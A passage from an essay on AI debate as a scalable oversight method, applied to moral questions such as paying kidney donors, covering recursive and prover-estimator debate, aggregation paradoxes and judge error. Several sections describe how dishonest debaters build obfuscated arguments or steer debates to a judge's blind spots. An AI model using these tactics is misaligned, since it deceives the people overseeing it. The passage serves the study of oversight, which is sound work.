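In the protocols described so far, an honest Alice has to go through the whole procedure M, including every question to the judge. For a rule on organ donation, her record might need an entry for every hospital, every kind of family and every way in which a dying patient's wishes could be unclear. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a record that people can check may be too long for an AI system to produce, even when the version that another AI system could check is short. Alternatively, the debaters can divide the question, argue about one part, divide that part again, and stop when the judge can decide what is left.

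### Recursive debate

Researchers call this recursive debate. In outline:

1. Alice answers the question, divides it into subclaims and says whether each is true.
2. An agreed rule, the aggregator, computes the answer to the question from the answers to the subclaims. If the result differs from Alice's answer, she loses at once.
3. The debate moves to one subclaim, usually one that Bob disputes, and Alice divides it in the same way.
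4. After a fixed number of levels, the judge answers the single question that remains. Alice wins if her answer matches.

In the prime-counting debate, the aggregator was addition, which nobody disputes.

Li and colleagues turn this into a formal condition. Write L(x) for the correct answer to a question x, y₁ to y_q for its subclaims, and M_D for the aggregator. Whenever M_D accepts a division, it must satisfy

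M_D(x, y₁…y_q, L(y₁)…L(y_q)) = L(x),

or in words, correct answers to the parts must yield the correct answer to the whole. At the lowest level, each claim must come down to one question that the judge H can answer. All parties agree on M_D before the debate, and people must be able to check easily that it suits the division in front of them. M_D may reject a division that is sound but hard to verify. A debater who proposes a rejected division loses.

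### Who supplies the rule

The simplest aggregator is AND, which accepts a claim if all its subclaims are true. Another is majority vote, as in the example of the published papers from Li and colleagues. Both suit questions where people agree on what would settle them.

People often agree on the ethical considerations but disagree about how to combine them. Two people may accept that paying kidney donors would save lives and would put pressure on people in debt, yet draw opposite conclusions. *Particular Reasons* (Berker 2007) describes a common picture of moral reasoning with the same structure as a recursive debate, in which ordinary facts about an action give rise to weighted reasons for and against it, and those reasons together determine whether the action is right. Berker calls the function from the reasons to the verdict the combinatorial function, which is the ethical counterpart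 of M_D.

Moral theories differ in how they combine considerations into a verdict. A simple utilitarian adds up the pleasure an action would cause, subtracts the pain and picks the action with the highest total. W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century philosopher, recognized seven kinds of duty, such as keeping promises and improving oneself. Berker reads him as also adding up the considerations on each side, but with weights that depend on the circumstances and that no general rule can provide. A follower of Ross and a utilitarian could therefore agree on every fact about kidney payments and still reach different verdicts. Berker doubts that Kantian theories reach verdicts by combining considerations at all.

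Whoever fixes the aggregator thus settles part of the moral dispute before the debate begins. One way to avoid this is to let the debaters argue about the aggregator too. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reports on debates between people about physics problems. Dishonest debaters sometimes made only correct claims that together suggested a false conclusion, so the honest side had no false claim to attack. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round: given these subquestions and answers, which answer to the main question is better? In the debate on kidney payments, Bob could accept all of Alice's subclaims and dispute whether they support her conclusion.

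This moves the rule from the aggregator to the judge. Maria and Daniel, who disagree about presumed consent, might well give different answers to the added question. The judge also has to consider all the subclaims together, which is practical for five but hardly for 99. A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post also doubted that opponents would often agree that every step is valid, because the most heated disputes are between people whose worldviews already include answers to the other side's arguments.

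### When a consideration changes with context

Moral particularists hold that no finite set of principles captures which actions are right. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, bases this view on two claims about reasons. The first, called holism, is that a fact that counts for an action in one situation may count against it, or not count at all, in another. The second is that reasons do not always combine by addition.

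The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates holism with a funny remark. That a remark is funny is usually a reason to make it, but may be no reason at all if the remark is also offensive. An audience that enjoys jokes enables the reason, and an overly sombre mood strengthens it. Similarly, if a payment would raise a donor's income, that is usually a reason for it. But if the donor is deep in debt, Ruth might see the same fact as part of what makes the offer hard to refuse.

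Whether a fact counts for or against a policy can depend on other facts. This threatens recursive debate because the judge at the end sees only one subclaim. If Alice lists "the payment would raise donors' incomes" as a point in favour, the judge will confirm that it would, but whether that counts in favour depends on facts in other branches.

One reply from generalists, who defend moral principles, is that reasons can depend on context in a regular way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge read Kant as holding that someone's happiness counts in favour of an action if and only if it is consistent with the moral law. This view is holist but still provides a rule. In a debate, Alice could add the subclaim "no donor would accept only because of debt" and use an aggregator that counts higher incomes as a benefit only if that subclaim is true. Dancy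 replies that even if such principles happened to hold, they would be "cosmic accidents". An accidental rule would still satisfy the condition on M_D, but the parties would have little reason to trust it in a new case.

Another reply is to include the context in the reason itself, so the subclaim becomes "the payment would raise the incomes of donors who have savings, understand the risks and could refuse". The direction of such a reason is less likely to change. But the more context a subclaim contains, the closer it comes to the original question, and the less dividing the question helps the judge.

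Berker objects to particularism itself. Particularists say that a reason "counts in favour" of an action. Berker thinks we no longer understand what this means if neither the direction in which a reason counts nor the way it combines with other reasons has to follow any pattern. Particularists could restore the meaning by accepting some regularity in how reasons combine, but then they would have to accept some exceptionless principles.

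The outcome of this dispute matters less for debate than it might seem, because M_D receives the question x as well as the answers, so it can combine the answers differently for different questions. Berker points out that even if reasons combine differently in different cases, a single mathematical function covers all the cases. Particularists deny that anyone could write this function down in finite form. If they are right, there is no aggregator for all moral questions. Both sides might still accept an aggregator for questions about kidney payments, as long as M_D rejects every division the aggregator doesn't cover.

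### A panel that accepts the parts and rejects the whole

Even if everybody accepts the rule, the condition can fail when several people share the role of judge. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes a court of three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. The first judge thinks the contract was valid but not broken. The second thinks the defendant did what the contract forbade, but that the contract was not valid. The third accepts both points. A majority therefore accepts each point, but only one judge finds the defendant liable.

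The same can happen with kidney payments. Suppose Ruth, Maria and Daniel agree that a public agency should pay donors if and only if payments would increase the number of transplants and donors would consent freely. Maria doubts that people in debt consent freely. Daniel accepts a signed form as enough evidence of free consent, but he expects payments to drive away unpaid donors.

| | Would payments increase transplants? | Would donors consent freely? | Should the agency pay? |
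|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maria | Yes | No | No |
| Daniel | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three panel members is consistent. But if H is the majority's answer, the panel says yes to both parts and no to the whole, although under the agreed rule yes to both parts means yes to the whole. Dividing the question therefore changes the answer. So if the majority's answer to any question is the correct one, M_D does not satisfy the condition, and neither completeness nor soundness follows.

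Alice could then win with either answer. She can defend "yes" by dividing the question, because the panel will confirm whichever part Bob disputes. She can defend "no" by leaving the question whole, if the rules allow it, because the panel will confirm that answer directly.

Designers can restore the condition by using the panel's votes only at the end points and defining the correct answer as whatever the rule computes from them. The theorem then applies, but it guarantees a verdict that two of the three judges reject. The verdict can even be one that everyone rejects. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise still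 has majority support, so a flawless recursive debate would conclude that they should make it.

Other methods of combining judgments share this problem with majority voting. List and Pettit prove that no method can always give a complete and consistent set of conclusions if it accepts any combination of consistent individual views, treats all people alike, and decides every proposition in the same way.

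They can let one person decide, which for a debate means relying on Ruth alone and ignoring Maria's and Daniel's views. They can vote only on the premises, as a recursive debate would, but then they must agree on which propositions are premises, and a panel that feels sure of its conclusion might prefer to reconsider a premise. Or they can vote on every proposition and hope that their views fit a pattern that keeps the results consistent. If an odd number of people can be arranged in a row so that, on every proposition, those who say yes are all to one side of those who say no, majority voting gives the consistent views of the person in the middle. Ruth, Maria and Daniel cannot be arranged this way. Discussion might bring them closer to such an arrangement, though List and Pettit note doubts about whether deliberation does this.

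### Flaws that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano found that, unlike in the cases so far, Bob often doesn't know which subclaim to attack, because dishonest debaters can build obfuscated arguments, whose errors neither side can locate. To build one, a debater starts with a false answer and picks a related subclaim that has about an even chance of being true. The debater then claims that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer. Only one of these two claims needs to be false, and it is hard to tell which. Repeating this at every level hides the error among more and more claims.

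In an example from number theory, Alice claims that a huge number is prime, although a quick test shows that it isn't. She divides the range of possible factors into intervals and says that none contains a factor. Bob would have to find a factor to name the false subclaim, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time for numbers this large.

A policy debate can have the same structure. Suppose a pension reform is fair only if none of 99 groups of retired people loses money. The budget shows that total payments will fall, so at least one group must lose, but the rules interact in ways too complicated for either debater to work out which. Alice claims that no group loses. Bob knows she is wrong, but he has to guess which group to pick, and he probably picks one that doesn't lose money.

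A judge can't easily tell this from an honest debate, in which Alice also defends a long argument and Bob also insists that there must be a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument here only if it is small enough that a random search would find a single flaw, or robust enough that it would be wrong only if it contained many flaws. They believe that many important decisions have no such justification.

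### Estimating instead of pointing

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate, Bob assigns a probability to each of Alice's subclaims instead of finding the flaw. Alice then chooses which subclaim to debate next and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns points in proportion to his error. At each level, the protocol compares Bob's earlier probability for a claim with the one implied by his new probabilities for its parts, and penalizes him if they differ. At the last level, it compares his probability with the judge's answer.

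In the pension debate, Bob can give each of Alice's 99 subclaims a probability of 98/99. If Alice doesn't know which group loses either, she will probably choose a group that doesn't lose, where Bob's probability is off by only 1/99. If she hides the error again one level down, his probability is off by about 1/9,801, so she gains almost nothing from the obfuscation.

The drawback is that Bob can use the same tactic against an honest Alice by expressing a little doubt about everything, so she needs an argument that survives this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a division ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a ρ·ε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong. This bound must hold however the errors are correlated. Li and colleagues use an equivalent measure from complexity theory called fractional block sensitivity.

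With d levels, the protocol guarantees the following:

- **Completeness:** if an honest Alice has a ρ-stable division at every level and can answer all the subclaims, her expected score is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however Bob plays.
- **Soundness:** for any strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who needs only somewhat more computing power and who keeps her average score to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly.

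Soundness does not depend on stability. If Alice uses an unstable division for a false claim, Bob can still keep her score down, but he can do the same when the claim is true. Instability therefore makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. Developers can also detect the problem, because Alice's average score falls below a known threshold if training fails to produce correct and stable arguments.

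The soundness guarantee is an average over all the questions in training. If the debaters can answer and stably divide nearly all of them, then at equilibrium Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, where designers choose ε. With ε = 0.01, that is more than 95%. If contested moral questions make up 3% of the total, she could get every one of them wrong and the theorem would still hold.

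The bound on Bob's work also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. For 99 subclaims, this factor is about 10⁸⁹, so the guarantee is practical only if Alice divides each claim into a few parts.

### How stable moral arguments are

We can find ρ for a simple rule by working out how small each subclaim's chance of error can be while the conclusion is still reversed. Suppose 99 considerations bear on a policy, and the rule follows the majority. If 66 favour the policy, the result changes only if at least 17 of them are wrong. An adversary who picks those 17 at random makes each of the 66 wrong only 17/66 of the time, so ρ = 66/17, or about 4. If only 50 favour the policy, one error is enough. An adversary who picks it at random makes each of the 50 wrong only 1/50 of the time, so ρ = 50.

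Under a different kind of rule, an act is permissible only if it violates none of 99 constraints. If the act violates none, a single error about any of them would reverse the verdict, so ρ = 99. But if it violates exactly one, only an error about that one would reverse the verdict, so ρ = 1.

| Rule and correct answers | Errors that reverse the verdict | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, 66 of 99 in favour | 17 of the 66 | About 4 | 64 |
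| Majority, 50 of 99 in favour | Any one of the 50 | 50 | 125,000 |
| No violations allowed, none of 99 violated | Any one of the 99 | 99 | 970,299 |
| No violations allowed, one of 99 violated | That one | 1 | 1 |

The last column applies to a debate with three levels, where Alice divides each claim into 99 parts in the same way, giving 99³ = 970,299 end points. If ρ is 4, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of steering a debate to a false end point even if he cannot tell which subclaims are false, and about 300 debates would expose a lie with 99% probability. If ρ is 99, his chance may be as low as 1 in 970,299, and checking every end point would then take less work than debating.

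Dividing the constraints into smaller groups doesn't help. If Alice repeatedly splits 128 constraints in half, ρ is only 2 at each level, but she needs seven levels, and 2⁷ is again 128.

Alice can therefore defend a true "impermissible" more easily than a true "permissible". To show that a bill is impermissible, she names the constraint it violates, then the clause, then the case, and the judge answers one question. To show that it is permissible, she has to defend every constraint at once. If designers reject arguments with ρ above 10, for example, a system that applies absolute constraints can win with a true "impermissible" but generally not with a true "permissible". Under a more forgiving rule, a bill is permissible if at least 270 of its 300 clauses are acceptable. When all 300 are acceptable, the argument that the bill is permissible has a ρ of about 10. Debate under a stability limit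 therefore works better for moral views that weigh considerations than for views on which one serious wrong is enough to make something impermissible.

Li and colleagues defend such a limit for the same reason that Chen and colleagues defend robustness, and the same objection applies. If one holds that a law must not wrong anybody, a single case should be able to decide the verdict.

Alice needs only one stable division, so she could look for a different argument. Suppose 14 of 21 countries with a similar law have had no violations. She could argue from this majority that the bill violates no constraint. That argument is stable, with a ρ of 3.5, but it fails the condition on the aggregator because correct answers about the 21 countries do not guarantee the conclusion about this bill.

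Stability matters only if Bob cannot find the flaw. If he knows which group of retired people would lose money, he can lead an ordinary recursive debate to it, and ρ makes no difference. Many moral objections concern flaws that are easy to point to, such as a clause that permits torture. Stability becomes important for laws with many scattered effects, which may treat somebody unjustly without anyone knowing who.

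### Closely balanced policies

Suppose 50 of the 99 considerations favour a policy and 49 oppose it. If ρ is limited to 10, Alice loses whether she defends yes or no, just as she would on clause 212 if opinion were almost evenly split. A minister therefore can't learn anything about the policy's merits from her defeat.

Alice can, however, defend the claim that the question is closely balanced, meaning that between 40 and 60 of the considerations favour the policy. At least 11 answers would have to change in the same direction to make this claim false, so ρ is 99/11 = 9, which is within the limit. This answer is also more useful to the minister, provided that the designers allow it.

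Another weakness of counting considerations is that the result depends on how Alice divides them. Suppose 49 favour the policy and 50 oppose it, so the correct answer is no. One of the 49 is that the policy would save lives. If Alice replaces that consideration with 51 separate claims, one for each region of the country, 99 of the 149 considerations now favour the policy. Each claim is true, and ρ is about 4. The argument passes the stability test but leads to the wrong answer.

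Bob's only defence is that the division is unfair. He wins only if M_D rejects it, which requires a standard for when two considerations are really one. Weights would help, since the 51 small considerations could share the weight of the original one. But then somebody has to settle the original moral disagreement about how much saving lives weighs against the other 98 considerations.

### The limit for black-box judgment

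A newer protocol by Li and colleagues strengthens the guarantee for stable arguments. Alice loses if Bob shows that ρ for her argument exceeds the agreed limit. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend only on the structure of the argument, so he doesn't need to know the answer to any subclaim. In the example with 66 favourable considerations, he picks one of those 66, and if the majority is actually against the policy, he finds a false one more than a quarter of the time.

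An honest Alice with a sufficiently stable division always wins. If Alice's answer is wrong, each debate exposes the error with probability at least 1/ρ^d, and Bob can repeat the debate until he is nearly certain to expose it. This guarantee holds for every question, unlike the earlier protocol's average-case guarantee, so a developer need not worry that the errors are concentrated in the 3% of questions that concern ethics. It still assumes that the aggregator and the judge's answers are correct.

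Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better under the same assumptions. They treat Bob and the verifier as one checker who sees Alice's whole argument and may put *m* questions to the judge. If every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that is right at least 90% of the time, whichever judge it faces, needs

m ≥ 0.8 · ρ^d.

With three levels, that is 52 questions if ρ is 4 and about 776,000 if ρ is 99. This is consistent with the cross-examination protocol, in which the verifier asks the judge at most one question, because Bob predicts the judge's answers to all the others and the bound includes those questions too.

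Like the argument about an odd or even number of yes answers, the proof compares two judges whose answers lead to opposite verdicts even though they differ only on end points that the checker will probably never ask about. For the bill with 99 constraints at each level, the second judge might differ from the first only in objecting to how one person is treated in one situation.

Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires relaxing the assumption that human judgment is a black box. They find it implausible that the methods behind IP = PSPACE would carry over, since one would have to "read the code" of human judgment. But they leave open whether a weaker assumption about the judge would help, or whether Bob could exploit being as capable as Alice. Chen and colleagues describe their protocol for oracles with an algebraic structure as a first step towards protocols for oracles that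 a simple machine learning model could learn.

A moral principle would be structure of this kind. Suppose Ruth objects to a payment exactly when the donor could not afford to refuse it. A checker who knew this would not have to guard against a second judge who agrees with Ruth about every donor except one, and could ask a few questions about the principle instead of thousands about individual donors. If Dancy is right, however, sound moral judgment follows no finite set of principles, and the black box may be a fair model of it. A developer who wanted to rely on a principle would need evidence that Ruth's answers follow it. If she departed from it in one unusual case, she might have made a mistake or noticed something the principle leaves out.

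## Moral error without an answer key

If Ruth, the judge in the kidney debate, departs from her own principle in one case, we need a standard other than her answer to call that a mistake. The theorems don't provide one, so anyone who applies them to moral questions faces a dilemma.

If the judge's answers define what is correct, the judge cannot err and the guarantee holds in full, but it ensures only that the verdict follows from those answers. If the judge can err, a verdict that follows from the judge's answers may be false, so the guarantee also needs a limit on the judge's errors. To measure those errors, we have to compare the judge's answers with correct ones. We can do that for questions about prime numbers, but if the question is whether a payment exploits a donor, the "correct" answers would have to come from other judges, and we would first have to show that those judges are right.

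Dropping the assumption that a question has a correct answer does not make the guarantees hold. According to UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda on formal guarantees, current theorems guarantee nothing for problems without a perfect answer, and "the debate could output anything".

### Separating errors from values

One might hope to find a judge's errors by studying the pattern of her answers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal them. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour,

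π = p(R).

For every π and every R, there is a planner p that makes this equation true. So even if we knew what someone would do in every situation, we could not rule out any set of values.

Scientists often choose between explanations by preferring the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity picks out the wrong ones here. Three of the simplest explanations of anybody's behaviour are that the person

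- wants exactly what they do and always acts on it;
- wants the opposite of what they do and always acts against it;
- wants nothing and acts from fixed habit.

A realistic account, with human values and particular human biases, is more complicated than any of these. Reversing both the values and the person's way of acting on them gives another account of about the same complexity.

The same problem arises if we treat a judge's answers as behaviour. Suppose Ruth always says that donors in debt do not consent freely. She may have understood something about debt, or she may value free choice and misapply the idea when donors are short of money. All her answers, including any future ones, would fit both explanations.

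Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need normative assumptions, which are assumptions about a person's values or reasoning that observation cannot supply. They note that people often agree about who is being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions. Maria and Daniel, who disagree about presumed consent to organ donation, would both call misreading the clause a mistake, but they share no assumption that makes either person's considered view on consent a mistake.

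### Strong debaters and a weak judge

In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, researchers had the correct answers, so they could measure how near-optimal debaters affected an imperfect judge. Irving and colleagues trained the judge and then left it unchanged. Before each move, the debaters simulated 10,000 continuations of the game with full access to the judge. Even when the judge saw only four pixels instead of six, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% with random pixels to 85.2%.

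Debate cut the judge's error rate from 40.6% to 11.1% with six pixels, but it also changed which errors occurred. The judge's mistakes were spread fairly evenly over the digits when the pixels were random, while in the debates most successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues trace this to a rule that debaters could reveal only pixels with ink. To refute a false 8, the honest debater would have needed to show a blank spot where an 8 has ink. The honest side was helped by another rule, which required the liar to name a false digit in advance. Without that rule, the honest side won only 74.4% of the six-pixel games.

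A moral blind spot could work the same way. Ruth pictures every donor as someone with savings, and an honest debater can correct this by describing a donor in debt. If the rules allow questions only about donors' stated wishes, the honest debater cannot correct her, and a debater who can predict her answers will exploit her mistake. The experiment is therefore a reason to check both the rules and the judge for errors that honest replies cannot expose.

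The digit experiment by Irving and colleagues gives no estimate of how often moral debates would go wrong. They could assign the honest role, count the successful lies and find the judge's weakness because they knew the correct digit in every image. Without that knowledge, they would have seen only that claims of 8 and 9 won unusually often, and could not have told whether the judge was easy to fool about those digits or the images contained many of them. Likewise, if debaters kept winning with arguments for paying kidney donors, the judges might have a weakness for such arguments, or the arguments might be right.

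### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Irving proposed in 2025 to protect a debate against systematic errors without knowing where they are. He starts with a procedure that would be safe if the judge made no errors, or only random ones. He then assumes that

P[H(x) is wrong] ≤ ε,

where x is a question drawn from some distribution μ. In other words, the judge errs on at most a fraction ε of questions, weighted by how often they come up.

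As before, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob tries to refute it, but Bob may now mark a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the procedure asks the judge a marked question, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives every choice of replacements.

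This protects against errors that nobody has identified. If the assumption is true, the judge's wrong answers make up at most a fraction ε of μ, so Bob could mark exactly those questions and correct the answers. An argument that survives every choice Bob could make would therefore also succeed with an error-free judge.

For example, suppose μ gives equal weight to 10,000 questions, of which 300 are about whether a clause of a bill is acceptable. The judge accepts all 300 clauses, and Alice argues that the bill is acceptable.

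| ε | Answers Bob may replace | If all 300 clauses must be acceptable | If 270 acceptable clauses are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | Alice loses | Alice wins, with at least 290 left |
| 1% | 100 | Alice loses | Alice loses, because only 200 may be left |

The requirement resembles the robustness that Chen and colleagues need for their single-prover protocol. But it means Alice can lose even when her claim is true and the judge has made no mistake.

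Bob cannot list every question he would reject, because there are far too many possible questions. Irving therefore suggests taking a snapshot of Bob, named Cliff, at the start of the debate. The verifier asks a fresh copy of Cliff about each question as it comes up, and also tests Cliff on random questions from μ to check that he does not reject too many. But Cliff would have to work out in advance which questions will matter. This could be very hard, and Irving does not know how to build Cliff up gradually during the debate. UK AISI lists as a related open problem whether the estimator in prover-estimator debate could block questions that exploit systematic human bias.

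### Ordinary questions and debaters' questions

The protection also depends on the choice of μ. It could describe the questions people normally face, which Irving calls the natural distribution, or the questions that trained debaters end up putting to the judge, the induced distribution. The two can be very different because debaters may concentrate on strange questions that people rarely meet, so a low error rate on everyday questions does not make a debate safe.

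Suppose 10,000 equally common questions come up about kidney donors, and Ruth is wrong about 50 of them, all concerning donors who own a house but are deep in debt. Her error rate is 0.5%. If trained debaters discover this weakness and steer nine out of ten debates to those 50 questions, she is wrong in at least 90% of the debates.

If ε is 1% of the natural distribution, Bob may replace 100 answers, enough to cover all 50 errors. But developers may not know how often each question comes up in ordinary life. They can always learn the induced distribution by recording what the debaters ask. If they measure ε against that distribution, though, Bob may replace only 1% of the answers Ruth gives the debaters, and the assumption that she is rarely wrong is false.

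Steering doesn't always make the judge less accurate. In the digit experiment, the judge made far fewer errors when the debaters chose the pixels than when the pixels were random, because one of the debaters was honest. On moral questions, though, the difference between the two distributions may be large. People have a lot of practice judging broken promises and unfair shares, but few have had to decide whether a dead stranger's silence counts as consent, which is the question a debate about the organ donation bill would end on.

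### Whether anyone can check ε

Irving wants assumptions about people to be plausible in advance and testable by experiment. In a comment on his post, the computer engineer Wei Dai objected that ε can't be tested this way, because for many of the questions we want judges to answer, we have no correct answers to check theirs against.

Dai also doubted that many true claims have arguments that could survive Bob's replacements. His analogy replaces the human judge with a halting oracle, which correctly reports whether any given program will eventually stop. Alice and Bob debate whether a program T stops, and μ gives equal weight to all programs. Only a tiny fraction of programs are relevant to T, so Bob can replace the oracle's answers about all of them without exceeding his limit. Unless Alice can prove without the oracle that T stops, she loses, even though the oracle is never wrong. Dai noted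 that this requires Bob to choose his replacements after seeing the question. The version with Cliff allows this because it takes the snapshot after the question is posed.

The analogy fits narrow moral questions well. Suppose 0.01% of the questions people normally judge concern organs from the dead, and ε is 0.1%. Bob can then replace every answer on the subject, so Alice cannot win with any claim that depends on those answers. The designers could restrict μ to questions about organ donation, so that Bob could replace only a few of the answers. But ε would then have to be the judges' error rate on organ donation, and Maria and Daniel disagree about which of them is wrong.

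Irving replied to the question of how to set ε, though not to the analogy. He suggested two approaches:

- In some cases, more resources will produce more accurate answers, for instance from teams with more expertise and more time. If developers also know μ, they can compare these answers with the ordinary judges' answers to learn something about ε.
- Developers can choose ε by what is competitive instead of what is safe. They raise it until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it a little. Irving said this option "isn't amazing" but expected developers to need it for many safety parameters.

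### More time and more expertise

Suppose ordinary judges answer 1,000 questions about organ donation in a few minutes each, and teams of specialists then spend a month on the same questions. The teams reverse 80 of the answers, for different reasons:

| Reason for the reversal | Number |
|---|---|
| The judge had a medical or legal fact wrong | 30 |
| The answer contradicted the judge's other answers | 20 |
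| The team gave more weight to the family's wishes | 30 |

The judges would probably withdraw the 30 answers that rested on false information and want to resolve the 20 contradictions, so these are errors by their own standards. But a judge who hears that specialists care more about the family's wishes may reply that she does not. The error rate is at least 8% if the specialists are right on the 30 questions where they disagree with her, but it may be only 5% if she is right. Teams of transplant surgeons and priests might also reverse different answers, and we would need a view about the moral question to decide which team has the relevant expertise.

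Some philosophical views hold that a judgment a person reaches after enough reflection cannot be mistaken. If one of these views is right, the month of work would come closer to supplying an answer key. Otherwise, more time only gives us another set of opinions to compare. UK AISI lists as an open question whether giving raters more time to reflect helps or hurts.

Disagreement can still reveal some error, as long as every question has one correct answer. If two teams give opposite answers to 20% of yes-or-no questions, exactly one team is wrong on each of those questions. Their error rates therefore add up to at least 20%, so at least one team is wrong on 10% or more of all the questions. The comparison sets no upper limit on their error rates for the remaining questions, because both teams may be wrong whenever they agree.

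The same reasoning applies when one person answers the same question in two wordings. In a valence framing effect, judgments change depending on whether a description mentions an option's good outcomes or its bad ones, such as lives saved or lives lost. McDonald (2021), in a meta-analysis of these effects on moral judgments, notes that researchers have taken them to cast doubt on the reliability of those judgments. A judge might approve of a rule under which 90 of 100 patients survive and reject one under which 10 of 100 die. The descriptions are equivalent, so one of the answers must be wrong, even if we don't know which.

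To measure how often wording changes people's moral judgments, researchers need to ask the same people about both wordings. If 60% of one group approve of a rule in one wording and 40% of another group approve of it in a second wording, anywhere from 20% to 100% of people might change their answer with the wording, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that all earlier work on moral framing compared separate groups, and argue that such comparisons cannot show how large the effects are. They tested four types of framing effect by presenting both framings to the same people. Philosophers still disagree about whether such effects are strong enough to make moral intuitions unreliable in general.

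Other warning signs also do not depend on a known answer. In a comment on Irving's post, Roger Dearnaley noted that people make more mistakes when tired, rushed or manipulated, and that manipulation tends to push the mistakes in a particular direction. Developers could discard judgments made under those conditions.

These tests can disprove the assumption about ε but not prove it, because a judge who calmly approves of slavery however the question is worded, and never contradicts herself, would pass them all.

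Choosing ε by what is competitive avoids having to measure error, but progress on moral questions is hard to define. In the bill example, where 270 acceptable clauses are enough, Alice wins if ε is 0.1% and loses if it is 1%. A minister who wants a recommendation has a reason to prefer the lower figure, although choosing it does not make the judge more reliable. The pressure to assume few errors would be greatest on contested questions, where verdicts are hardest to obtain.

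A more defensible use of ε on such questions is to set how much disagreement between judges a verdict should withstand, which the designers can choose openly. If Alice wins, every judge who differs from this one on at most a fraction ε of μ would also accept her claim, whichever judge is right. Maria and Daniel differ on one question in 10,000, so when a single unacceptable clause is enough to reject the bill, any ε of 0.01% or more prevents Alice from winning with Maria as the judge. That seems reasonable when two such similar judges disagree about the bill.

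### Research that confirms a wrong answer

Giving judges more time does not reliably correct their mistakes, even when correct answers exist. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each of a question's two possible answers was to be correct. They then read an answer from GPT-4, a model from 2023, with a warning that it was right most of the time but not always. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a new estimate. Around half also received six suggestions from GPT-4 on what to look up to check its answer.

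The suggestions made no significant difference. Participants who received them got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for the others. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, so anyone who copied it would have scored 75%. On average, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

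A preliminary experiment with 192 people and an older model had a similar result. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who discussed the questions with it were right 69% of the time. Those who also read a short argument for each answer scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score. These experiments tested simple aids and people without specialist training, and Recchia and colleagues caution that they provide little evidence about stronger methods such as debates over several rounds.

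These experiments counted an answer as wrong if it conflicted with one that experts had verified. Without the verified answers, researchers would have seen only that people studied a question and became more confident, which looks like success. Researchers also need known answers to tell whether judges who change their minds become more accurate. In one of Carro and colleagues' comparisons, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%, although the drop may have been due to chance.

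Confirmation bias may be harder to overcome in ethics. On the legal and medical questions, the facts limited it somewhat, since participants moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. Someone who spends 20 minutes looking into whether donors in debt consent freely will find thoughtful people on both sides and no statute or textbook that settles the question, so they could hold almost any position without finding anything that disproves it.

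Researchers could still measure part of the bias. They could divide the judges into two groups by coin toss, then have an AI system argue to one group for paying kidney donors and to the other for only reimbursing donors' costs. If the judges' final views depended on which side they had heard first, something irrelevant would have influenced them. The test assumes only that a coin toss has no bearing on what donors should receive. It would not show which group had reached the better view.

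### Arguments that share an assumption

If developers reward whatever judges approve of, training can also concentrate mistakes where judges do not notice them, because it removes only the mistakes they do notice. The false 8s and 9s that succeeded in the digit experiment are a small example. Some tasks without clear criteria of success are still easy to supervise. People can tell whether a picture contains a bus, for instance, even if they cannot say exactly how. Bowkis and colleagues see the danger in AI safety research tasks that people judge less reliably.

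Correct pieces of research can add up to a false conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next AI model is not secretly pursuing its own goals. Suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same account of how AI models work, and that account has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are misleading may be 20%. They conclude that existing oversight methods, including debate, do not handle this kind of correlation satisfactorily.

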